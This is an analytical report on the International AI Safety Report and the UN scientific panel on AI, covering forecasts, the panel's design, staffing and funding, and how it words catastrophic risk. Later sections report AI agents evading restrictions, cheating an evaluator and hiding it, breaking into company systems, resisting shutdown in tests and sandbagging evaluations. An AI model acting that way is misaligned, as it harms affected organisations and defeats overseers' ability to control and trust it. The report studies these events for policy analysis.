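The forecast about six years of progress happening in two matters most for the danger discussed here, because governments and safety researchers will have less time to react if AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI would outperform people on research projects lasting a month. That is a conditional probability of the kind climate scientists use, but it concerns the speed of progress. Estimating the probability of a disaster would also require estimating how people would respond.

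The OECD contributed four scenarios for 2030. AI progress stalls in one, slows in another, continues at its recent pace in a third, and accelerates in the last until AI equals or surpasses people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical parallel. For instance, aircraft speeds climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing improved faster and faster for twenty years.

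The OECD judges all four scenarios plausible. Bengio and colleagues found little agreement on which was most likely and attached no probabilities to them. The IPCC made the same choice with its emissions scenarios in 2000, and Schneider's objection applies here too, because a minister who has to plan for 2030 will give each scenario some weight whether or not the experts do. The 20% from the pilot study might have suggested a rough weight for the fastest scenario, though the forecasters were answering a slightly different question.

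The opening of the chapter on risks contains the broadest caveat, which is that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". This is fair to researchers who doubt some of the dangers, but it means that readers cannot tell from the list which risks the writers take most seriously.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say the 2026 edition is meant to help with what they call the evidence dilemma. AI improves quickly, but researchers need time to find out how people use a new system and what harm it does. Governments that act early may commit themselves to rules that don't work or that cause harm, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

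The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why good evidence arrives slowly. Tests done before a model's release poorly predict what it will do in practice, a problem the report calls the evaluation gap. Companies have commercial reasons to keep important information to themselves. Some abilities also appear suddenly, with less warning than a gradual improvement might have given. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

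People can misjudge the effects of AI even in their own work. The International AI Safety Report cites a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. Researchers can time a programmer's work, but they will find it far harder to measure how much a chatbot adds to the danger of a terrorist attack.

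The worst dangers are the hardest to study because they depend on systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory experiments. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on "emerging risks", those that come from the most capable AI, because policymakers have the least evidence about them.

Governments do face this dilemma, but describing it does not tell them what to do. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing £200 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.5%. A finance minister who hears that some experts call the disaster implausible and others call it likely has learned almost nothing about whether the chance is above 0.5%.

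The two mistakes may also differ in how easily people can undo them, since a parliament can repeal a bad law, though often slowly, but no one can reverse an extinction. Bengio came close to this argument at the end of the interim report, where he appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that a serious enough threat can justify action before the evidence is complete. He called it urgent to reach consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks, which are modest steps.

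He was careful partly because the rules forbid policy recommendations. The 2026 report tested that limit again by calling contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". The UN panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, discussed the dilemma in its own preliminary report. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the panel argues that governments which wait for clear evidence may miss their chance to respond.

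### Complaints about focus and balance

Pouget and colleagues praised the interim report as the biggest step so far towards a global understanding of the risks, and then listed its limitations. It covered only general-purpose AI and left out systems such as facial recognition, which already affect many people. It discussed risks at length but not benefits. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich. The UK had drawn up the procedure on its own and given the chair full control of the text. The writers used only published sources, which excluded classified research and companies' private data.

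Two of these critics also worked on the report. Kwan Yee Ng was in the interim report's writing group, and Scott Singer joined the group for the 2026 edition. Their involvement may explain the paper's friendly tone, but it doesn't make the list of limitations less accurate. Pouget and colleagues regarded most of those limitations as trade-offs for producing a report so quickly.

Some of the complaints are now weaker. The UK government (2025) says that the chair and the advisory panel agreed the principles and procedures for the first full edition, so governments' nominees have at least accepted the UK's rules. Companies and civil society groups now review the drafts. Companies can do so without disclosing their own information, however, and in 2026 the International AI Safety Report still listed their secrecy among the main obstacles to managing risk.

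According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the November 2025 update reported that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during the year, but that it was still uncertain whether the frameworks worked in practice.

The report's scope has moved further from what its critics wanted. The January 2025 edition had covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. In 2026, after what they describe as extensive consultation, Bengio and colleagues dropped these as separate subjects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They kept a section on jobs and added one on people's ability to make their own decisions. They argue that the UN panel can deal with AI's broader effects on society. This is a reasonable division of labour, but people who worry more about discrimination than about loss of control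 now have to look elsewhere for an assessment.

The chair's power over the text raises a different concern about balance. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he has the final say on every sentence about that threat. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent his views, but the list of contributors is better evidence of balance. The senior advisers for 2026 include Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote that argument, was in the writing group.

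A list of names cannot show how much influence each person had, but the text does not read as if the chair imposed his own opinion. The interim report gives the sceptics' case on loss of control in some detail, and the 2026 summary states plainly that AI at the time could not cause it.

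## How the UN panel on AI was designed and staffed, 2024 to 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI grew out of a recommendation by the High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of advisers that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The group spent nearly a year mapping the gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that these discussions lacked a scientific basis of shared facts, according to Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on governing AI.

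Governments took up both proposals in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then guided negotiations on the details. The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325.

### The terms of the resolution

The UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) creates a panel of 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, based on existing research into the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary.

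The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs. One co-chair must come from a developing country and the other from a developed one. The members may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that the same resolution established.

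The panel's work is limited to the "non-military domain", so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or the use of AI in nuclear command. Any probability of catastrophe it published would have to exclude those dangers. The boundary will sometimes be hard to draw, because criminals and armies can use the same hacking tools.

### What each side wanted

Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, and he describes the negotiations over the panel in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a light link to the panel to guide its administration and governance. Oweke writes that the richer countries of the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel.

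The Global North largely won on the first point, since the resolution creates no body of governments to oversee the panel. Developing countries got one of the two co-chairs and a promise of "due consideration" for candidates whom governments nominate. They also had reason to welcome the third revision of the draft, in June 2025, which required "balanced geographic representation". The founding paragraph of the second revision (UN, 2025) had not mentioned geography. In the fourth revision, in July, delegates tightened the military exclusion by applying it explicitly to the panel's activities.

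Delegates' statements on the day of adoption fit Oweke's account of who made concessions. According to the UN's record of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up their core priorities. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, was pleased with the outcome and said the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first.

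Both sides agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which fund much of the research it would assess. Governments also wanted to limit the influence of the UN's own agencies. Oweke describes these agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donor funds, and as sometimes giving governments self-serving advice. He says governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies.

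The resolution only asks Guterres to provide "appropriate" support from across the UN system. In practice, the office coordinates the secretariat with help from other agencies and also raises money for the panel.

Negotiators left the UN panel's working methods almost entirely open. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was politically expedient. At the IPCC and IPBES, member governments decide how experts prepare reports, settle disagreements and handle conflicts of interest. The UN panel's 40 members had to work out these procedures themselves, mostly in online meetings, with their first report due within months.

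### Forty places for 2,600 candidates

Guterres opened a public call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and roughly one in 65 got a place. His *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* lists the three UN bodies that reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.

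The resolution required Guterres to look for outstanding expertise in AI or related fields, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. It barred UN employees from membership and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. Guterres then recommended a single list of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint.

The list had 19 women and 21 men, with 37 nationalities among them. China, Germany and the United States each had two members. The geographic spread is somewhat narrower by workplace. According to the UN's *Panel Members*, the members from Iran, Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis all teach at American universities. They may still know their home countries' problems well, but the mix of nationalities is a less reliable guide to which research communities the panel draws on.

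At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he leads both of the international AI assessments. This makes it easier to avoid duplicating work, but it also makes agreement between the two weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected bodies would be.

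### The United States demands a vote

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025. It was willing to object alone, since at the same meeting it asked for a recorded vote on another text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. In February 2026, it asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 member states did not vote. Euronews (2026) reported that Russia, China and European allies of the United States voted in favour.

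The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Global Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN's record. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reported that she also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that she criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members.

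The panel cannot set rules or even recommend them, so the fear of regulation doesn't match its powers. The complaint about selection is better founded. The United Nations has published its criteria and the number of applicants, but its *FAQ* does not explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40.

Ukraine abstained because of one person on the list, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The UN lists him as a managing director at the bank, Sberbank, and as chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

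The British representative voted for the list but wanted the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

### How the members agree on a text

The table compares the panel's procedure with the IPCC's.

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' oversight body | Plenary of member governments | None |
| Who decides what a report covers | Governments, after a scoping meeting | The panel's members, within the resolution |
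| Who chooses the experts | A Bureau that governments elect | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints |
| Government review of drafts | At least eight weeks | No provision for it |
| Approval of the summary | Line by line, by consensus of governments | None |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | One year |

The UN says the panel's findings do not need UN approval, so a government that disliked a figure for the probability of catastrophe would have no session at which to remove it. The government could also disown the figure, because its delegates would never have agreed to it.

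The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a looser kind of consensus among its members. Its preliminary report of July 2026 describes the contents as "a broad consensus" and says the panel expects no member to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", in which "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous".

Bengio and Ressa told the General Assembly on 19 June that the members had divided into seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to child safety (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Each member ranked the groups and chose where to contribute, and could also read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. Volunteers acted as facilitators, keeping each group on schedule but having no extra say over its text.

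At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members also created a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions. Most members attended two or three meetings a week. The panel produced the report about three months after its members first met, and called it preliminary because they could not cover the whole subject in that time.

In Madrid, the members worried that one person could hold up the report over a sentence. They decided that each member would read the final draft and either sign off on it or refuse. The panel would record any refusal at the end of the report and publish anyway. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody had refused, and that no member could veto the majority's view.

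He spoke of keeping to matters on which "a sufficient majority" agreed but did not say how large that majority had to be, so it could mean 21 members or 38. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (*Tech Policy Press*, 2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its way of treating minority views. They argued that the panel had smoothed over disagreement, even though its task includes documenting it.

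Ressa had acknowledged to delegates that when 40 scientists must agree, they build towards the centre, and the result is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That is true if the members who lost arguments were mostly the more worried ones. But seeking consensus also removes reassuring claims that only some members believe, so readers cannot tell from the finished text whether the compromises made it more or less alarming.

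Outside experts have had little involvement so far. The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report both send drafts to large numbers of reviewers, whereas the UN panel describes wider consultation as a later step. In June Bengio said only that the panel might set up a mechanism for such consultation. Oweke adds that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel can respond to events within weeks, but working that quickly gives outsiders less time to catch mistakes.

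Despite the rule against recommendations, Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries, asked whether the report would include concrete and actionable ones. Bengio said it would not, because giving advice would quickly politicise the panel. India's delegate, who had urged the panel to stick to its mandate, also asked it to give the benefits of AI as much attention as the risks. Governments can make such requests in public, but the panel's members are free to ignore them.

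### Members who work for technology companies

Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, as Oweke pointed out. The UN's list shows who they are.

| Member | Nationality | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Leader of AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind |
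| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Research director at Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce |

None of the members is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. The four members from industry can supply knowledge that academics lack, and they cannot outvote the other 36. But they are more closely involved than the company staff who comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, because they help write and approve the panel's text. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of industry influence, and notes that some of these firms are accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

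The resolution requires candidates to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and to keep doing so after their appointment. When the EU's delegate asked how the panel manages conflicts of interest in practice, Ressa listed continuing disclosure, confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. The members have also promised, under the UN's rules for experts on mission, not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other outside source.

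The UN learns of conflicts of interest through these rules, but they do not specify what happens next. Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations by individual members, and called for a standing committee with rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. They compared the panel with three other bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Publishing the UN panel's declarations would let outsiders check, for example, whether a Meta employee had drafted a passage about Meta's models.

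### Who pays for the panel

The General Assembly asked Guterres to support the panel "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. At a press conference, a journalist noted that the UN was talking about running out of money in July. According to the UN's transcript, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to fund a purpose of global interest.

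The preliminary report acknowledges four donors of money or help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund that began with the fortune of eBay's founder. Under the resolution, voluntary contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency". Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel has named its donors but has given no amounts or conditions and has not separated money from other help. They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Their article discloses that Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel and that *Tech Policy Press* has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

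On 25 September 2026, Ahmed (2026) made a sharper accusation in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reporting that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. Four days earlier, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) had announced the panel's first thematic brief, about OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems.

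The donor list supports part of the accusation. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by *The Guardian* quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet. The disclosure did not give the size of the stake, and the fund that supports the panel may not be the legal entity that holds the shares. Anthropic would also have received new money only if it sold the shares itself.

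The other three donors are governments, so the donor list alone does not establish a tie to an investor in OpenAI. Members could have such a tie through their employers or funders, which their unpublished declarations might show. Even a confirmed conflict would not establish the direction of any bias in the findings, because an investor in Anthropic could gain from either a gentle assessment of Anthropic or a harsh one of OpenAI.

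Governments keep some power over the panel's future, though they cannot edit its findings. During a review of the Global Digital Compact due in 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. The current members' terms run until February 2029, so governments could change or end the panel's mandate before those terms end.

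## What the UN panel has said about catastrophic risk, July to December 2026

The UN panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its members wrote the report in about six weeks, using figures up to May, according to the United Nations transcript of the launch briefing. Only a few passages cover catastrophic risk, because the report also covers subjects such as farming, schools, jobs and child safety. In September the panel discussed catastrophic risk again in a brief about AI agents that had broken into another company's systems.

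### How the preliminary report words the danger

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives its broadest warning in the executive summary, writing that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". For example, novices could use AI for cyberattacks or to misuse biotechnology, and people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. The table lists this warning and the more specific ones.

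| Subject | The panel's wording | What the wording commits the panel to |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe in general | The gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | The chance is above zero |
| Agents that disobey | There are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" | Some already do, but the panel gives no rate |
| Loss of control | The risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more agency | The chance is rising from an unstated level |
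| AI that helps to build AI | This "increases the likelihood of loss of control" | The chance is rising from an unstated level |
| Engineered pandemics | AI lowers the expertise needed, but the extent of the risk is "poorly understood" | AI helps more than it did, but the panel takes no view on the overall chance |

The panel does not define a scale of confidence or likelihood in the report. It uses "likely" in the ordinary sense, as in its statement that national security concerns "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". Nothing in the report supports reading the word as the IPCC defines it, to mean at least a 66% chance.

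The panel's sentence about guarantees matters because the panel adds that agents have already violated instructions, in some laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Without that addition it would mean little, since engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never collapse either. But for models lying and cheating to avoid a shutdown, the panel cites a 2024 survey of AI deception, which is old evidence for a claim about the systems of 2026.

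In its two warnings about loss of control, the panel says it expects the risk to rise but does not estimate its current level. A risk that doubles could go from one in ten thousand to one in five thousand, or from 10% to 20%. The panel expects a rise because overseers have no dependable way to detect a model that hides its abilities or aims, and because developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress. On one test of AI research skills, agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on tasks of eight hours. The panel regards those results as a minimum because models have improved since.

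The panel lists engineered pandemics among the subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". Loss of control is not on the list, although the panel elsewhere calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. The list only gives examples, so the omission may mean nothing. Still, a minister could reasonably conclude that the panel is more confident about loss of control than about engineered pandemics, and the panel gives no confidence ratings that would confirm or correct that impression.

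The preliminary report also leaves out the disagreement among experts, which the panel is supposed to document. Every edition of the International AI Safety Report notes that some researchers find loss of control implausible, but the preliminary report's passages on loss of control mention no such disagreement.

The panel's evidence on hacking is much more specific. One standard test asks AI agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best preview models of 2026 succeeded in 83.1% of its 1,507 tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One model also found a flaw that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These results measure what AI can do under test conditions. To estimate the chance of a disaster, the panel would also need to know who will have access to such models, what they will attack and how quickly defenders will repair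 the flaws.

### A median for productivity and none for catastrophe

The panel did publish experts' numerical estimates on another subject where it was unsure, AI's effect on the economy, and these estimates differ enormously. A conservative one is that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital). Intermediate estimates put gross domestic product 5–7% higher after the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply.

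As a point of reference within this range, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a large survey in which economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and forecasters with good track records estimated US productivity growth in 2030. The median estimate was 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9–2.0% if AI advances rapidly. Over five years, those rates would add up to about 6% and 10%.

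The panel is inconsistent about what the 1.2% measures. The main text describes it as the whole group's estimate of AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as the economists' estimate of total productivity growth. The footnote's version implies a smaller effect from AI, since productivity would probably grow somewhat without AI. Either way, the forecast includes a number, a country, a date and a second number for a stated condition, and readers can compare it with official statistics in 2030.

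The panel lists macroeconomics and productivity as uncertain subjects, along with engineered pandemics. It still published a survey result on productivity, so uncertainty alone does not explain why it gives no survey, median or range for catastrophe. The subjects do differ. Economists have decades of productivity statistics and largely agree on how to define productivity, whereas experts on AI catastrophe have no past cases and no common definition. These are good reasons to trust a catastrophe survey less, but weaker reasons to omit one, because the panel could have published the result with a warning, much as it noted that different assumptions could greatly change the productivity forecasts.

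The productivity study also found that most of the experts' disagreement remained when they considered the same scenario for AI progress, so they differed mainly over how the economy would absorb AI. Governments could learn from a similar study of catastrophic risk whether experts disagree more about the technology or about how well people would handle it.

### What the co-chairs said at the launch

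Bengio went further in the panel's press release than the members had in the report. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". The report says instead that there is no guarantee that agents will follow instructions. An agent that deletes the wrong file has violated an instruction, but much more would have to go wrong before it caused a catastrophe.

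Ressa's remarks were closer to the text. She told reporters at the briefing that "control is not guaranteed" and that no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would follow instructions. She called even this consensus text "alarming enough".

Bengio was more cautious when a journalist asked how urgent the situation was. According to the United Nations transcript, he described several plausible futures. Some researchers believe that progress has reached a plateau. He saw no evidence for that, but allowed that companies could "hit a wall" within a month. Others expect rapid growth to continue, and some people at AI companies think AI could match the best human AI researchers within 18 months to two years. It might then design ever better versions of itself. Bengio said that he was agnostic about this, but that societies were not ready for it.

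He advised decision-makers to choose policies that would work in any of these futures. Lempert and colleagues gave similar advice on climate policy, but they also suggested working out how probable a bad future must be to justify a different policy, which he did not.

A reporter from Agence France-Presse then compared the panel with the IPCC and asked whether it should at least be able to warn that a certain path could mean the end of humanity. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. This is a good defence of the rule against policy recommendations, but it does not answer the question about extinction. A panel can address how likely AI is to end humanity without recommending anything, because that is a question of evidence, even if the evidence is poor.

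Another of Bengio's answers conflicts with the report. He told a Reuters journalist that economists typically reach different conclusions about AI because they have different expectations of its future capabilities. The productivity study, the only one in the report that measures this disagreement, found that most of it had other causes. Bengio was speaking without notes about a large literature, and other studies may support him.

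UN officials also went further than the panel. Secretary-General Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), the kind of advice that the panel's members are not allowed to give. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a UN press release that AI can displace workers and widen inequality, and that these realities are now "independently verified". But the panel had reviewed existing studies and found that research on jobs did not yet allow a clear conclusion.

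### What companies let outsiders see

The companies that build the most capable models also hold most of the evidence about them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, they largely design their own safety evaluations. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess against common standards. Without similar scrutiny, it writes, assurance that AI is safe "largely depends on developer goodwill".

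The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for this passage, so the agreement between the two bodies is not independent confirmation. Both bodies are probably right, since few outsiders have full access to the leading models.

Better access would not solve every problem with the tests. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and many tests are now so easy that they cannot distinguish a very capable model from a better one. A model that recognises a test might also hide a dangerous ability by performing badly on purpose, whether or not a person has told it to.

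Researchers are trying to get around this by looking inside the models. One approach is to train a second program to judge, from a model's internal activity, whether the model is being honest. Independent evaluators could check such a program on a closed model only if the company gave them deeper access. Evaluators would also benefit from data on how people use models after release, but companies have no common standard for sharing it without exposing private conversations.

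This dependence would affect any estimate the panel made of the probability of catastrophe. The published evidence will look too reassuring if companies suppress worrying results to protect their sales, and may look too alarming if they publicise frightening abilities to make their models seem powerful. The panel's mandate covers existing research, so the panel cannot order tests to show which bias is larger. At the launch, Bengio suggested that universities and other public organisations could supply some of the missing evidence if governments invested more in research outside the companies.

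### The September brief

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026. AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, no human directed the individual steps.

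The panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's involvement makes the account more trustworthy than one based only on OpenAI's statements, but the panel still learned of the event partly through the company whose safeguards had failed.

Bengio summarised the brief's argument in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). Researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system that had a misaligned goal, was capable enough to pursue it and operated in an environment that let it do so. In his view, all three had now occurred together in a real system.

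The brief explains how training can give a model a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what people intended. Developers reward a model for high scores, so it may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). Greater capability helps it find loopholes and conceal what it has done. The environment includes the access a company gives its agents and the controls it puts around them. The environment was the easiest of the three factors to fix, and the panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

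The incident is better evidence than a laboratory demonstration because the agents did real damage to an outside company. It weakens the argument that misaligned behaviour appears only in artificial experiments. But people stopped the agents, so the three conditions can occur together without leading to a catastrophe. The panel also cannot estimate a rate from one incident. It would need to know how many comparable agents ran without trouble, and companies hold those records.

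The brief defines loss of control as any situation in which people cannot reliably control an autonomous AI system, whereas the International AI Safety Report also requires that they have no clear way to regain control. An agent that evades its operators for a month before they shut it down might meet only the brief's definition. A probability estimated under one definition would therefore be too high or too low under the other.

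### What the brief says about likelihood

Unlike in July, the panel reported in the brief that experts disagree about catastrophe. Some consider outcomes such as human marginalisation or extinction "plausible", while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely", according to a passage quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The panel adds, "No reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available."

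The two groups of experts may disagree less than their wording suggests. Someone who thinks extinction has a 2% chance could call it both plausible and highly unlikely. "Highly unlikely" does not appear on the IPCC's scale either, where the nearest terms cover chances of up to 10% and up to 5%. Governments can learn from the sentence that experts disagree, but not whether they disagree about the probability or only about which word to use for it.

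The last sentence of the passage is more definite than anything in the preliminary report. Many people have published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the panel has found none that it considers "reliable".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says on its web page for the brief that the brief "does not estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control". It adds that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. According to the press release, the panel does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. The panel is right not to, because a lack of reliable estimates is compatible with a high probability as well as a low one.

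The press release uses stronger language elsewhere. It calls the possibility that training gives agents goals of their own an "insidious and grave concern", and says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A reader who sees only these phrases could easily conclude that the panel thinks a severe loss of control is probable.

### Critics who blame the companies

Some critics think the panel pays too much attention to what AI might do and too little to the people who build it. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the writer Salvaggio (2026) traced the problem to the preliminary report's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is "designed to operate" with some autonomy, but it dropped both phrases in 2023. The European Union's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024.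 The UN panel's definition, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", mentions neither design nor objectives.

Salvaggio argues that governments will copy this omission into their policies. He also sees in it the influence of Bengio, whose warnings about existential risk he regards as free advertising for the industry. His comparison of the definitions is accurate, but the OECD had removed the human designers from its definition more than two years before the panel first met, so the change is weak evidence of Bengio's influence. The rest of the report also says a good deal about companies, including the finding, which Salvaggio quotes, that the main drivers of harm in AI persuasion are "design and deployment decisions".

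The September brief came closer to what he wanted. It includes a note that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

That did not satisfy Tucker and colleagues, who point out that the brief later describes agents that "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of their group. Nobody can observe willingness in a log of an agent's output, so this breaks the brief's own rule. They also deny that such output reveals any intention, because a language model only produces text that is plausible given its training and input. Even if they are right, the danger remains, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the agent intended it.

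Tucker and colleagues argue that OpenAI's system "did exactly what it was built to do". In their view, harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. The panel's explanation is similar, as it also combines a goal with a permissive environment. They disagree mainly about responsibility, since the panel sees a problem of controlling AI, while Tucker and colleagues see a company that failed to secure its tests.

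They also object to how the panel uses catastrophic risk. The brief acknowledges that experts disagree and that no reliable estimate exists, but they read it as still relying on the possibility of catastrophe to justify concern. They argue that corporate misconduct is reason enough for governments to act, through liability law, without taking sides in a scientific dispute.

That argument is persuasive for incidents like the one at OpenAI, but less so for the largest dangers. As the brief notes, courts would struggle to establish what caused the harm and what counts as reasonable care, and the losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. A company with £50 billion in assets can pay only 5% of £1 trillion in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. A government deciding how much more to require of that company would still want to know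 how probable the disaster is.

### From Geneva to the next report

The panel intended the preliminary report to give the Geneva dialogue of 6 and 7 July a common scientific starting point. It published the full text in English and French and the executive summary in all six official UN languages, so some delegations had only the summary in their working language. Bengio recalled that many of the questions at his and Ressa's meeting with member states on 19 June were about the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without, and about countries' dependence on foreign systems, so catastrophe may not have been the delegations' main interest.

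Two days after the panel released its September brief, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security. The panel had suggested in its press release that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure at one company can spread across borders. The brief therefore reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems, for example by reporting incidents and using several layers of safeguards. It presents these as options, in keeping with the rule against recommendations.

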